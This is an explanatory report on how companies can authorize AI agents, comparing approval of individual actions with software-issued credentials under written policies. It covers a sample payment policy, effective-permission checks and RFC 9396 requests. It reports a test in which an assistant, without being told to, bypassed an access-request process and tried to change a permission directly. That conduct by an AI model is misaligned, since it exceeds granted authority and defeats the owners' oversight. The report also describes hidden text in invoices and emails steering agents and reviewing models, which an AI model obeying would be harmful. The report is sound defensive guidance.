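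This kind of proof would be especially useful for agents that act for customers, since a shop has no access to the customer's systems. The identity company Proof says its x401 protocol lets a website require evidence of a customer's identity and approval before accepting an agent's action. The customer reviews the action and confirms it biometrically, and the website can verify the signed result itself.

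### Too many actions to approve

South expects people to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. Akeyless, which sells a gateway that decides most requests by rule, says that agents in a large company take thousands of actions an hour and that anyone asked to confirm each one would be approving them automatically within a day. This is a seller's prediction, not a measurement.

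Supporters reply that they propose asking a person about only some actions. The accounts-payable agent could read purchase orders freely but would need approval only for payments. Onyx, another vendor, lets administrators choose whether each kind of action is always allowed, referred to a person or denied.

A person can also approve several calls as one operation. If the controller sees all nine supplier payments on one screen and the gateway will run exactly that list, she needs to decide only once. South's advertising agent could ask the analyst to approve a new division of the budget, then make the hundreds of calls needed to carry it out. This works as long as the reviewer can take in the whole list. With 400 payments, the controller will probably look only at the total and a few familiar names.

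A company can reverse the default and have the gateway hold every call for approval except those on a list of harmless ones, so that an operation nobody listed can't run unchecked. This is safer, but it produces more approval requests, especially in the first weeks, when the list is short.

### Reading data

The case for approving each action is much weaker when an agent only reads data. Suppose a hospital's billing agent opens one patient record for each question it answers. Because each read looks like the one before, a reviewer would have no more reason to refuse the 4,000th than the first, even though approving it could leave the agent with the details of 4,000 patients.

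Auth0 lists access to a user's health records among the uses of its approval system. That makes sense if the patient approves the request, since she knows whether she asked a question about her own care. A hospital employee who sees a request for a stranger's record usually doesn't know whether the patient asked anything.

Supporters would let the agent read what its job requires but have a person approve any export, upload or outgoing email that contains records. This needs few decisions, and the reviewer can see how much data is leaving and where it is going. It depends on the gateway covering every route by which data can leave.

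Requiring approval before an agent sends data out doesn't help when reading the data is itself the harm, for example when an agent opens the file of a patient whose care has nothing to do with its task. Approval may also come too late if the agent runs on another company's model, because that company receives the record as soon as the agent reads it. South suggests software that masks personal details before they reach the model. This is a sensible protection, but it follows a rule and doesn't involve human approval.

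The agent could instead ask to read "the 40 accounts with bills more than 90 days overdue". A reviewer can judge that request because they can see how many accounts it covers and infer its purpose. But approving it is almost the same as approving a read-only token for those 40 accounts. For reading, there is a stronger case for approving the credential, because a narrow scope limits what the agent can collect even when each read looks harmless.

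### Small steps that add up

Suppose the company requires approval for payments above $10,000. An agent that pays one supplier $9,000 a day for five days sends $45,000 without anyone's approval. The agent may have done nothing wrong, since the supplier may have sent five invoices. But the controller set the limit because she wanted to know about sums that large.

*AADP* (Saha, 2026) proposes that the system deciding on each action should keep a record of earlier ones. Its budgets would apply across tools with different names, so payments through the ledger and the bank's own service would count towards the same total. With a weekly budget of $10,000, the gateway would let the first $9,000 payment through and refer the second to the controller. It could show her both payments together.

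Totals are less useful for changes that can't be added together. An agent might create a supplier record on Monday, change the contact address on Wednesday and pay the first invoice on Friday. If the controller sees only Friday's payment, it looks routine because the supplier is already on file. A better approval screen would show her that the same agent created the record four days earlier, but someone has to anticipate that she will need to know this.

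The reviewer can also judge a step better if she knows the task it belongs to. *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, would pass on the person's original intent along with the permitted actions. The controller could then check why an agent told to pay this week's invoices is trying to edit a supplier's address. Saha notes that this draft sets no limit on total spending, so it would also need something like his budgets.

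For production systems, the approval can often come at the end of the agent's work. A coding agent can make its changes in a test environment without interruption and ask for approval before it deploys them to the live service. The reviewer then sees the complete set of changes and the test results. This doesn't work if the agent has to repair the live database directly. A reviewer can still stop a single command that would delete 200,000 orders. But if the repair consists of forty small edits that make sense only together, the reviewer has to follow the whole job to judge any one of them, which takes about as much work as doing the repair.

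## The case for approving the rules and letting software issue the credentials

A finance controller who approves payments one at a time mostly applies unwritten rules, such as requiring a known supplier, the usual account and a sensible amount. Supporters of pre-approved policy want her to write those rules down and have colleagues check them. Software would then issue a credential for any request that fits the rules and send her only the doubtful ones.

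Writing a rule takes longer than answering a request, which supporters consider an advantage because it allows more careful review. A financial controller may give a request on her phone only a minute, but she can spend a week on a draft rule, testing it against last quarter's payments and asking the security team how a thief would exploit it. Software also applies the finished rule the same way at any hour, so an agent can restart a failed server at three in the morning if someone has written a rule for restarts.

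Automatic issuance also makes narrow credentials practical. If a person must approve each credential, nine narrow tokens need nine approvals, so a team has a reason to ask for one broad token instead. When software issues tokens in a fraction of a second, the agent can get a new one for each payment and let it expire. A thief who copied one could make only a single payment, to a supplier the company already knows.

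In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax points out that narrow tokens make a leaked credential less useful but don't stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. The rules have to prevent that misuse.

### NIST on approval fatigue

NIST's August post supports part of this case. Fisher and Galluzzo compare frequent approval requests with a login attack in which the attacker sends prompt after prompt until the victim blindly approves one. An agent that keeps asking for access can create the same habit in its user with no attacker involved. Her logged approval is then poor evidence that she agreed to anything. The post lists overuse of human approval among the practices companies should avoid, alongside shared logins and static tokens.

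Fisher and Galluzzo offer no measurements of how people respond to agents, so their argument depends on the comparison. They also identify a second risk in frequent questions. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets an agent ask its user for more information partway through a task. An agent could use this to ask for the user's password, and the protocol includes a specific warning against such requests.

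One suggested remedy is for someone to approve a "flight plan" of the agent's actions before it starts, which could reduce approval fatigue and keep sensitive information out of prompts. A flight plan covers one job, whereas a policy covers every job of the same kind.

The October principles from Booth and his colleagues also allow human approval when the stakes are higher. Biometric Update reports that the principles separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a record of its actions that the agent can't alter. In what security specialists call the confused deputy problem, an attacker tricks a trusted program into using its powers for the wrong party. Stopping such attacks takes several of the principles together, including deterministic access decisions, meaning that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. Written rules can provide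 that consistency, unlike a tired approver.

Organisations are meant to apply the principles according to the risk of each transaction, so they still have to decide which requests need a person's approval. Galluzzo warned at the Authenticate 2026 conference that policies must avoid exhausting people with consent requests, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

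### A policy for the accounts-payable agent

A policy for issuing credentials within the entitlement that the controller has already granted might look like this:

```
ACCOUNTS-PAYABLE AGENT, POLICY VERSION 7
Owner: finance controller          Expires: 31 March
Use the first rule that fits the request.

1. REFUSE if the agent is unregistered or suspended.

2. ISSUE a 15-minute read-only token
   if the agent asks only to read invoices and purchase orders.

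3. REFUSE if the agent asks for anything except creating payments.

4. REFUSE if any payment
     is above $25,000, or
     goes to a supplier who is not on file, or
     goes to an account other than the one on file.

5. ISSUE a 15-minute token for the listed payments only
   if every payment is $10,000 or less, and
      every payment matches a purchase order, and
      every account number has stayed the same for 30 days, and
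      payments under this rule total $50,000 or less in 7 days.

6. ASK THE CONTROLLER about any other request.
   If she does not answer within 4 hours, REFUSE.
```

On Thursday the agent has to pay nine suppliers a total of $61,000. The packaging supplier's $18,400 payment is over the limit in rule 5, so the agent makes two requests. The server immediately issues a token for the other eight payments, which come to $42,600, and sends the controller a single question about the packaging supplier. She has time to phone the supplier and confirm the account number.

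The controller can also use the policy to work out the worst-case loss. Without her approval, the agent can send at most $50,000 in any seven days, and only to accounts that have not changed for a month. The second condition guards against fraud that begins elsewhere. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that changes suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system then approves the changes automatically. Rule 3 stops the accounts-payable agent from making such a change. If a different agent made one last week, rule 6 sends the payment to the controller.

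The ledger or a gateway has to compare each payment with the list in the token, and the agent must have no way around the server. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do so.

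The article's remedy is to check the policy and then authorize the agent to submit one specific request. The system accepts that request only once, and the authorization expires if unused. If the reply gets lost and the agent tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. Payments need the same protection, because an agent that gets no response from the ledger may pay a supplier twice.

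Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends more human involvement than this policy provides. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets agents read without approval, but its baseline requires one reviewer even for low-risk changes. It recommends stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders, perhaps from several people or through a separate channel. By that standard, a person should review all nine payments. AWS also recommends considering circumstances that version 7 ignores, such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies.

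The company could defend rule 5 on the grounds that the amounts are small and the accounts are established. This is a judgement about how much the company can afford to lose, and the controller should make it knowingly.

### Approving changes to the policy

Once software issues credentials under a policy, changing the policy becomes the high-risk event. A thief who can edit the payment rules doesn't need to get each forged invoice past a reviewer. Even an honest change to those rules authorizes payments that nobody will review individually.

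Suppose the accounts-payable manager is tired of waiting every week for approval of the packaging supplier's invoice. She proposes version 8 of the rules, which raises the limit in rule 5 to $20,000 and the seven-day total to $75,000. Thursday's whole batch would then go through without waiting for anyone's approval. The change also adds $25,000 to what the agent could lose in a week, and the request for approval should state that figure at the top.

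The manager can propose the change, but the controller should approve it because she is responsible for the ledger. A second approver from the security team should check what other access the agent has. Nobody who drafted the change should approve it, and no agent should be able to put it into effect. Thakker recommends the same separation for agents that manage infrastructure. These agents may propose a change and test its effects, but the change needs the same review as a person's before it is applied.

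Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone have tried a fuller procedure in a joint proof of concept that uses AI models to turn contracts into network access policies. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* lists four safeguards before a policy goes live: a dry run, human approval of high-risk identity changes, a controlled rollout, and tests with deliberately conflicting or incomplete data. For version 8, a dry run could replay last quarter's requests and list every payment that would no longer reach the controller. The tests could include a forged purchase order and a supplier whose bank details changed the day before. The company could then use the new version at one site before extending it to the others.

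Vodafone's Steffen Krippner says an AI agent can finish in a day a process that typically takes an engineer several weeks. If companies can write policies that quickly, the people who approve them may face a new stream of requests and the same approval fatigue the policies were supposed to relieve.

A change to the rules can tighten one limit and loosen another. Version 8, for example, might raise the payment limit to $20,000 but allow payments to only three suppliers. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, counts one set of permissions as no wider than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect. A company could use that test to decide which changes need full approval. Version 8 would need full approval because it raises the payment limit, even if its supporters called it a tightening.

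### How policies widen

Policies tend to loosen over time because people complain every week about a limit that is too low but don't notice one that is too high until the company loses money. Approvers can also miss the total effect of small increases. Five increases of 20 percent would take the $10,000 limit to almost $25,000, but each approver would see only a modest change from the previous version. Approvers should therefore see the original version as well as the latest one.

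A policy can also widen without anyone editing it. Many approval screens offer an option such as "always allow", which turns one decision into a standing rule. AWS calls this a persistent trust grant and accepts it for routine operations, but notes that people then exercise judgement when they make the grant instead of at each operation. It recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, form of input or resource, and making grants auditable and revocable. AWS also says that high-risk operations should either be ineligible or need fresh confirmation at set intervals, and that no grant should cover every future operation of a given type.

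Rule 5 is a standing approval for financial transactions, so by AWS's reasoning it needs regular confirmation. Version 7 therefore has an expiry date. If nobody renews it by 31 March, the agent can no longer make automatic payments, and the controller will soon find out.

### Letting a language model decide

In one variant of this position, a second language model reviews each request that the agent makes. The model might recognize that an invoice for garden furniture is odd for a packaging company, which a written rule can't do. The authorization server gives it the clerk's instruction, the scope the agent wants and a policy in ordinary language, such as "pay only for goods this supplier normally sells". The model then recommends that the server issue the credential, refuse it or ask a person.

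People still approve the policy in advance, but they can't predict its results as they can with rule 5. The model may treat two similar invoices differently, and a new version may apply the same wording differently. The arrangement is therefore hard to reconcile with NIST's call for deterministic decisions.

If the reviewing model reads the whole invoice, hidden text that misled the agent may mislead the reviewer too. AWS says that risk classification can't rely on a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request. It would let fixed rules make the final decision and treat the model's opinion as an optional input that those rules check. A developer could instead show the reviewing model only the payee, the amount and the clerk's instruction. This removes most of the places where text could be hidden, but the model then can't see the garden furniture on the invoice.

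Such a reviewer is safest when it can make decisions stricter but never looser. The model may send a payment that fits rule 5 to the controller, but it cannot release the token for a payment that rule 4 refuses. An attacker who fools the model then gains nothing beyond what the written policy already allowed. Some false alarms will take up the controller's time. A company that lets the model overrule a refusal is relying on it for security, and would need good evidence of how often it makes mistakes.

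### Authority that changes with the evidence

A policy can become unsafe even if its text doesn't change. Suppose the company tested its agent on 500 old invoices before approving rule 5, and the agent's supplier then replaces the underlying model. The payments are now being made by a model that the company didn't test.

Shajari proposes that people set a ceiling on an agent's authority and that software work out how much of it the current evidence supports. Evidence counts only if it is still valid and applies to present conditions. He writes the ceiling as A and the authority in force at time t as A_eff(t), and requires that

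A_eff(t) ⪯ A

where ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect". The agent's authority shrinks when evidence lapses and can recover, up to the ceiling, when new evidence arrives. After the model update, for instance, software could suspend rule 5 and send all payments to the controller until the new model passes the tests.

This can happen even if the agent hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, a company has evaluated a trading agent under certain assumptions about market volatility. After a severe disruption, that evaluation no longer applies, so the agent may have to trade smaller amounts, get human approval or only make recommendations.

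Software must also catch actions that it authorized before the change. Shajari gives the agent's authority a version number. An order authorized under version 41 may still be waiting in a queue when the trading limit falls and version 42 begins. A checkpoint then rejects the order before it reaches the broker, and the agent has to seek authorization again. Santos-Grueiro's final check catches approvals that someone has withdrawn or that no longer match the facts. Shajari's check also covers a loss of confidence in the agent, even if nobody has withdrawn an approval or edited the policy.

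Shajari tested the design only in a simulated trading system, and he doesn't claim it prevents harm in other fields. A company using it would have to decide which changes in an agent's behaviour matter. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* recommends reducing or revoking an agent's privileges when its behaviour changes materially. But an accounts-payable agent behaves differently at every month end, and if software cuts its access each time, suppliers will go unpaid and someone will switch the check off. A sensible rule would let software reduce authority by itself but require a person to confirm any increase, since a mistaken reduction only causes delay.

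### Requests that nobody foresaw

Resilient Cyber's *Identity is the agentic AI problem* argues that nobody granting an agent permissions can fully know what it might do, so careful permission-setting is "a design-time exercise applied to a runtime problem".

Version 7 handles unfamiliar requests by refusing them or asking the controller. That is safe, but it works smoothly only if such requests are rare. Paying suppliers is repetitive enough for this, but repairing a live database isn't, because each fault may need commands that nobody has used before. A policy for repairs can still set limits, for example by requiring a recent backup and capping the number of rows the agent may change. The agent has to ask before going beyond those limits, and a difficult repair may produce so many questions that the policy saves little work.

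A request can also fit the rules in a way that nobody considered when writing them. The agent from the earlier example, which pays one supplier $9,000 a day for five days, would get all five tokens under rule 5 if each payment matched a purchase order. The total is within the weekly limit, and version 7 has no limit per supplier. Replaying old payments might not reveal this gap if no supplier had ever invoiced in that pattern.

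### One wrong rule, many wrong credentials

If a rule is wrong, the software approves every bad request that fits it, whereas even an inattentive approver would stop some of them. Suppose someone types 3 days instead of 30 in rule 5. A thief who changes a supplier's bank details on Monday can then collect payments from Thursday. If forty subsidiaries use the same policy, each with its own $50,000 weekly limit, up to $2 million a week in automatic payments is at risk.

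In Bradshaw's imagined case, the purchasing agent runs for two weeks before an audit finds orders that exceed its authority. A company can shorten that delay by having a person check a random sample of automatic grants every week. It can also set a limit across all subsidiaries and stop automatic issuance when the total rises unusually fast.

Wrong rules are easier to trace and correct than careless approvals. Once the company finds the error in rule 5, it can fix the rule in one place, cancel any tokens still in use and list every payment that software authorized under it. If twelve tired approvers had made the mistakes, someone would have to re-examine all their decisions.

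### Who answers for an automatic grant

When software issues a credential, no one has approved that particular request. Mark McClain, chief executive of the identity company SailPoint, argues in @IT's *AIエージェントは増えるが「守れている企業はほとんどない」* that a person must still be responsible. He says that even if a whole team consists of agents, somebody in the organisation gave it the work, and he doubts that regulators would accept the explanation that no human was responsible. Enterprise Security Tech reports a similar demand that someone approve what each agent can do, which systems it can reach and what risks it may take.

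Several people contribute to a bad payment, so naming a single owner isn't enough to settle who is responsible. The log should record the request, the policy version, the rule that applied and the facts the server relied on, so that an investigator can tell what failed. If the payment fitted a badly written rule, the people who approved that version of the policy should answer for it. If the server misapplied a sound rule, its operators should. If the rule was sound but the purchase order was forged, the investigator needs to talk to whoever controls purchase orders.

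Supporters of an issuance gate object that the investigator may find the person who wrote the rule left years ago. Giving the rule an expiry date largely answers this objection, as long as renewal involves a real review. If the controller changes jobs in January, her successor has to approve version 7 by 31 March or the automatic payments stop. A successor who approves it becomes responsible for what the policy allows.

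## What a reviewer should check in a credential request

Depending on the company, a finance controller may approve a fifteen-minute token, a single $18,400 payment or a set of rules such as version 7. In each case she has to work out what the agent could do once she agrees. If she can't tell that from the request, it makes little difference which of the three her company asks her to approve.

In May 2026, six national cyber agencies published the guide *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It tells organisations to limit entitlements to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", according to *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, a summary by the software vendor Zuplo. A reviewer should look for those three things and about ten others in a credential request.

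### The fields of a request

The request should identify the agent and its version, because the model or tools can change while the name stays the same. If the company tested version 3 of the accounts-payable agent and the request is for a payment token for version 4, the controller should see new test results before discussing amounts. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends knowing which model each agent runs on, who owns it and what it can access. The reviewer should check the owner's name, because if that person has left the company or the field contains only "Finance", perhaps nobody will answer for the agent. According to Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026), a security team that can't name an agent's owner, purpose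 or retirement date already has an ungoverned agent.

The request should also name the person the agent is acting for. Otherwise, a warehouse clerk with no access to the ledger could ask the agent to pay a friend's company, and the agent's own permissions would allow the payment. The controller can catch this by checking whether the clerk could have made the payment himself. The field may be legitimately blank for an overnight run, but the controller should then ask what started the run. The task description lets her spot permissions that the work doesn't need. If she knows the task is a weekly supplier run, for example, she can object to a request for payroll records.

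The resource field shows whether the request covers a whole system when the agent needs only part of it. In an example from FedScoop, an acquisition specialist can open several document repositories, but an agent that summarises documents in one of them may only need to read a particular dataset. The list of operations shows whether the request includes writing when reading would be enough. The data class, such as "supplier data" or "health data", reveals sensitive contents that the resource's name doesn't suggest. A folder called "invoices" might include medical bills that the company pays for injured employees. A limit on money, rows or records shows how far the agent could go by repeating an operation that is harmless on its own.

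A credential that lasts much longer than the task leaves the agent with access it no longer needs. Help Net Security recommends that temporary agents expire automatically and that access for long-lived ones be regularly justified. If the agent can delegate its access, the reviewer is also approving agents she has never heard of, so she should usually refuse. When a second agent is needed, NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification that would carry the details of an authorization along a chain of calls and help narrow it at each handover.

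A reviewer should check which network destinations the agent can reach, because an agent that can open invoices and connect to any web address can send those invoices anywhere. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that in October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies recommended strict lists of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for traffic. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but the practices can also apply to companies that deploy them.

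The request should say who can revoke the credential and how long that takes. If revocation takes an hour and the token lasts fifteen minutes, the reviewer should assume that nobody can revoke it before it expires. Sixty percent of organisations couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, according to figures from the vendor Kiteworks, which Zuplo cites with a warning about their origin. The request should also say whether the agent's actions can be undone, who would undo them, how they would do it and when someone last tried. Just writing "reversible" isn't enough, because a bank recall, for example, may depend on the payee's bank.

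### Why a scope's name can mislead

A fully completed request can still understate what the agent will be able to do. It describes the access the company intends to grant, but the agent's effective permission, meaning what the systems actually allow, may be much wider.

Inherited roles are a common reason an agent can do more than its token's label suggests. Suppose the agent's account belongs to a "finance staff" group, and three years ago someone gave that group the right to edit supplier records. If the ledger checks only group membership, the agent can still change a supplier's bank account with a new token labelled "read invoices". NIST lists this gradual build-up of access, known as entitlements creep, among the reasons broad permissions remain a problem.

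The resource may also have permissions of its own. If a reporting server runs queries under its own account, an agent with permission to "run reports" may be able to read everything the server can read, even without direct access to the data. A resource can also contain credentials for other systems. For example, a shared folder may contain a password.

A modest request can also be dangerous when combined with access the agent already has, as with the agent that could both read customer records and send outside email. Surapani and colleagues note that such combinations of tools may cross organisational and data boundaries.

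### Working out effective permission

A reviewer or a tool can work out effective permission in rounds. The starting set, P₀, contains everything that the requested credential and the agent's existing access allow directly. To build it, the reviewer expands each group and role into individual operations and removes any that a fixed refusal blocks. Each round then adds whatever the agent could gain by using the permissions found so far:

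Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ ∪ R(Pₙ)

R(Pₙ) is the set of permissions the agent could obtain by using those in Pₙ, and ∪ combines the two sets. The calculation ends when a round adds no new permissions.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent asks for "read reports" so that it can look up last month's totals. It can already send email outside the company, so P₀ contains reading the reports folder and sending email. In the first round, the reviewer finds a configuration file in the folder with the password for the nightly backup account. In the second, she looks up that account and finds that it can read the whole ledger, including payroll, and delete old backups. A third round finds no further access. Approving "read reports" would in effect let the agent email the payroll to anyone or delete old backups.

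A tool can do much of this by reading role definitions from the identity system, searching for stored passwords and keys, and following each account it finds. The company can then test the result. Biometric Update describes a workplace assistant that checks an employee's effective permissions after someone approves her access to a dashboard, in case a licence or account restriction still blocks her. The assistant checks her own account, because a test with a service account would show only that the service account has access. A tester can use the same method to look for too much access, by signing in as the agent, trying to open the payroll and confirming that the attempt fails.

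The calculation will miss anything absent from the company's records, such as a password in a scanned image or an undocumented power in a vendor's software. According to the October guidance that National Law Review describes, organisations should expect agents to find and exploit such gaps frequently. A reviewer who can't establish what a resource can reach should therefore treat the request as high-risk until someone has tested it. Fixing the problem is sometimes better than refusing the request. In the example, changing the backup password and removing it from the folder would make the request much safer and also protect the company from everyone else who can open the folder.

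### Rich Authorization Requests

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "create payments". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a more detailed format, also known as RFC 9396. A request can include a parameter called `authorization_details`, which contains a list of objects written in JSON, a common text format made up of named fields. For the packaging supplier's invoice, the list might look like this:

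```json
[
  {
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "locations": ["ledger-payments"],
    "actions": ["create"],
    "instructedAmount": {
      "currency": "USD",
      "amount": "18400.00"
    },
    "creditorName": "Northfield Packaging",
    "creditorAccount": {
      "supplierId": "S-2071",
      "accountNumber": "000123454471"
    },
    "invoice": "INV-88213",
    "maxUses": 1
  }
]
```

The type determines which other fields the object may contain. The standard includes five common fields, covering locations, actions, kinds of data, a specific resource and levels of privilege. The designer of the ledger's interface can add others, such as the invoice number and one-use limit in this example. The authorization server must refuse a request that contains an unknown field or lacks a required one, so a developer who misspells `maxUses` gets an error instead of a token without that limit.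 But a developer can still leave the limit out if the designer made it optional.

An object in a credential request asks for every combination of the actions and kinds of data it lists. If an agent lists "read" and "create" as actions and "invoices", "suppliers" and "payments" as kinds of data in one object, it is asking for all six combinations, including permission to create suppliers. If it only needs to read invoices and suppliers and to create payments, it can request just those three permissions with two objects, one for reading and one for creating.

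The meaning of each value depends on the system that receives it. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of an interface where "write" includes the right to read and "admin" covers every operation, but other designers may define the same words differently. A reviewer needs to know how the ledger defines "write" before she can judge a request for it.

A traditional scope left in a request can also give the agent more access than the newer details describe. When a request contains both, the server must consider both and show the user the combined request, but each interface has its own rules for combining them. If a team adds a precise payment object but leaves the old "create payments" scope in place, the agent may still be able to pay anyone. The standard recommends that each interface use only one of the two formats.

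It offers no general method for deciding whether one request is broader than another. Shajari's test for whether a change widens an agent's permissions therefore needs separate rules for each type of request. A company would need those rules to renew a token automatically without accidentally widening its permissions.

The token may also differ from the request, because the server can add details during approval. For example, an agent might ask to read bank accounts without specifying which, and the user then chooses two. The company should therefore record both the permissions the agent requested and those it received.

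Using these details with an outside bank takes more preparation. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the standard provides no machine-readable description of each type, so the developers on both sides have to agree on its contents separately. The draft would let an agent look up such descriptions and let a server reply that a request lacks a necessary detail. A community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) similarly reports that agents expect fine-grained answers from access systems that are still maturing.

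### A broad request and a narrow one

The accounts-payable agent could ask for access to the ledger in either of the following ways. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Broad request | Narrow request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Finance agent | Accounts-payable agent, version 4.2 |
| Owner | Finance department | Accounts-payable manager |
| Person represented | Not stated | The clerk who started this week's run |
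| Task | Supplier payments | Pay nine listed invoices |
| Resource | Ledger | Payments section of the ledger |
| Operations | Read and write | Create payments |
| Data class | All financial data | Payment details for nine suppliers |
| Limit | $25,000 per payment | $61,000 in total, each payment once |
| Duration | 30 days | 15 minutes |
| Right to delegate | Yes | No |
| Network reach | Any address | Ledger only |
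| Revocation | Not stated | Controller or security team, within one minute |
| Can anyone undo it? | "Yes" | Bank recall, if the payee's bank agrees |

Suppose the company has $3.2 million in its account and the bank allows $400,000 in outgoing payments each day. The broad request limits the size of each payment but not the number, so the agent could reach the daily limit with sixteen payments of $25,000. Over a 30-day period with 21 banking days, the daily limit would allow $8.4 million in payments, which is more than the account contains. If no new money arrived, the agent could empty the account in eight banking days, so the worst-case loss from direct payments is $3.2 million.

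The agent could also cause a less noticeable loss, almost as large, without making any payments itself. "Write" covers supplier records, so the agent could replace the suppliers' bank details on the first day, and the company would then send its payments to the wrong accounts. If the company pays suppliers $1.5 million a month and takes two months to discover the change, it loses $3 million, half of it after the token has expired. The broad request also lets the agent send the company's financial data to any address, and these figures don't include the loss from that.

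Under the narrow request, the agent can lose at most $61,000, provided that limit covers everything the agent does with the token. If the limit applied to each batch instead, and the ledger accepted repeated payments, an agent that submitted the whole batch every minute could try to send $915,000 in fifteen minutes. Only the bank's daily limit would then hold the loss to $400,000. The ledger also has to enforce the list of payees. If it does, any mistaken payments go to companies the controller knows and can ask for a refund, unless a thief has already changed one of the accounts on file.

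### Money, personal data and production systems

For money, the controller should check the payee's account number rather than rely on the name, which anyone can type on an invoice. She should check the total amount and number of payments allowed, as well as the limit on each payment. She also needs to look for any power to change payees, directly or indirectly. An agent that can edit purchase orders could create a match for a false invoice, and one that can edit contracts could make an inflated payment look correct. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the six-agency guide includes a similar scenario, in which compromised agents approve payments and modify contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs.

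For personal data, the reviewer should check whether the stated purpose requires all the fields and people the request covers. Suppose a hospital's billing agent has to send reminders to 40 patients with overdue bills. It needs each patient's name, address, balance and due date, which comes to 160 items. Access to 60 fields for all 90,000 of the hospital's patients would expose 5.4 million items. The reviewer can ask of each field whether the agent could still send the reminders without it, as it could without the diagnosis. She should also ask whether the limit on records covers the whole task or only one query, because an agent that may read 40 records at a time could soon read them all.

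A precise request may still omit the purpose. Lodderstedt and colleagues give an example of a request to read a medical record, with separate values for the kinds of data and for sensitive categories such as HIV. A reviewer could see that the agent is requesting HIV-related information, but not why. Even if the hospital adds a purpose field, it may not be able to limit the agent to the stated purpose. According to Kiteworks figures that Zuplo cites, 63 percent of organisations couldn't enforce limits on what agents used their access for.

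For production systems, a reviewer should first check whether the agent will work on a test copy or the live service. A database called "orders" may exist in both, so the request needs an identifier unique to one of them. In its comments on NIST's concept paper, 1Password asked NIST to treat writing software and deploying it as separate use cases because the threats are very different. A coding agent's token for the test environment should therefore not work on the live one.

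The reviewer should then look for destructive operations, including those with names that sound harmless. "Update" can overwrite every row in a table, and "change retention period" can delete years of records overnight if someone sets the period to one day. The reviewer should also check for permission to create scheduled jobs, because a job may keep running after the agent's credential expires.

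Backups determine how much of the damage is permanent. Suppose a shop takes 500 orders an hour, its last backup is four hours old and a full restoration takes three hours. If the agent deletes the orders database, the shop loses 2,000 orders that it may have to reconstruct from emails and payment records. With sales of $20,000 an hour, it also loses up to $60,000 during the restoration. These estimates assume that the backup works and that the agent can't delete it too. The reviewer should ask when someone last restored the database from a backup, and whether the requested credential gives access to the backup storage.

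### Who should write the text a reviewer sees

The agent shouldn't write the description of its own request. If it has misunderstood the task or a forged invoice has misled it, its summary may contain the same mistake. The authorization server or gateway should build the text from the fields that the ledger will enforce. For the packaging supplier, the controller might see:

> Pay $18,400 once to Northfield Packaging, account ending 4471.
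> Account on file since March 2021.
> The agent cannot change supplier records.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that approvers judged better when software built the display from the request itself. The study tested language models and simulated people, not real reviewers.

Each organisation has to decide what this text includes, because Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the presentation to it. A poor template could hide the account number even though the request contains it. The controller should write the template for payments, since she knows which details would make her refuse. The security team should add a line with the results of the effective-permission check. The agent can give its reason for the request in a separate box labelled as its own explanation. TechRadar's opinion piece similarly argues that investigators should treat an agent's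 account of itself as a claim, not as evidence.

The server also has to control the values it inserts into the template. A thief could register a supplier under the name "Northfield Packaging, approved by the finance director", and the controller might read the last five words as part of the system's own message. The server should take the name from the supplier file and show it in a clearly marked field, with a fixed identifier beside it. Biometric Update's access assistant also uses system identifiers, because they stay accurate when a display name changes. If two dashboards match the user's description, it asks her to choose. After approval, a separate service reads the account, dashboard and access level from the stored request and ignores anything the agent says about them.

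A detailed approval screen can disclose personal data. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that an attacker might use the screen to read information that was encrypted in the request, and they suggest showing only part of that information. For the hospital's reminders, the reviewer probably needs the number of patients and the list of fields, but not the patients' names.

### What a reviewer cannot judge

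A reviewer can't tell from even a complete request what the agent will do later, because an agent that states a plan at 10:30 may change it after reading an invoice at 10:40. If the controller would approve the token only because the agent's stated plan is to make small payments, the token needs a lower payment limit.

A reviewer also can't predict how an agent will react to text written by outsiders. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the chain of people and agents who passed on authority from the route by which information reached the agent. An email inbox involves both, because the agent needs authority to read it and any message in it may contain instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. A credential request can show that a clerk authorized the agent to read suppliers' emails, but not what next week's emails will contain or how the model will respond to them. The company can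 reduce the danger by letting the agent read with one token and pay with another. This prevents a hidden instruction from triggering a payment while the agent is reading, but the agent may still retain the instruction when it receives the payment token.

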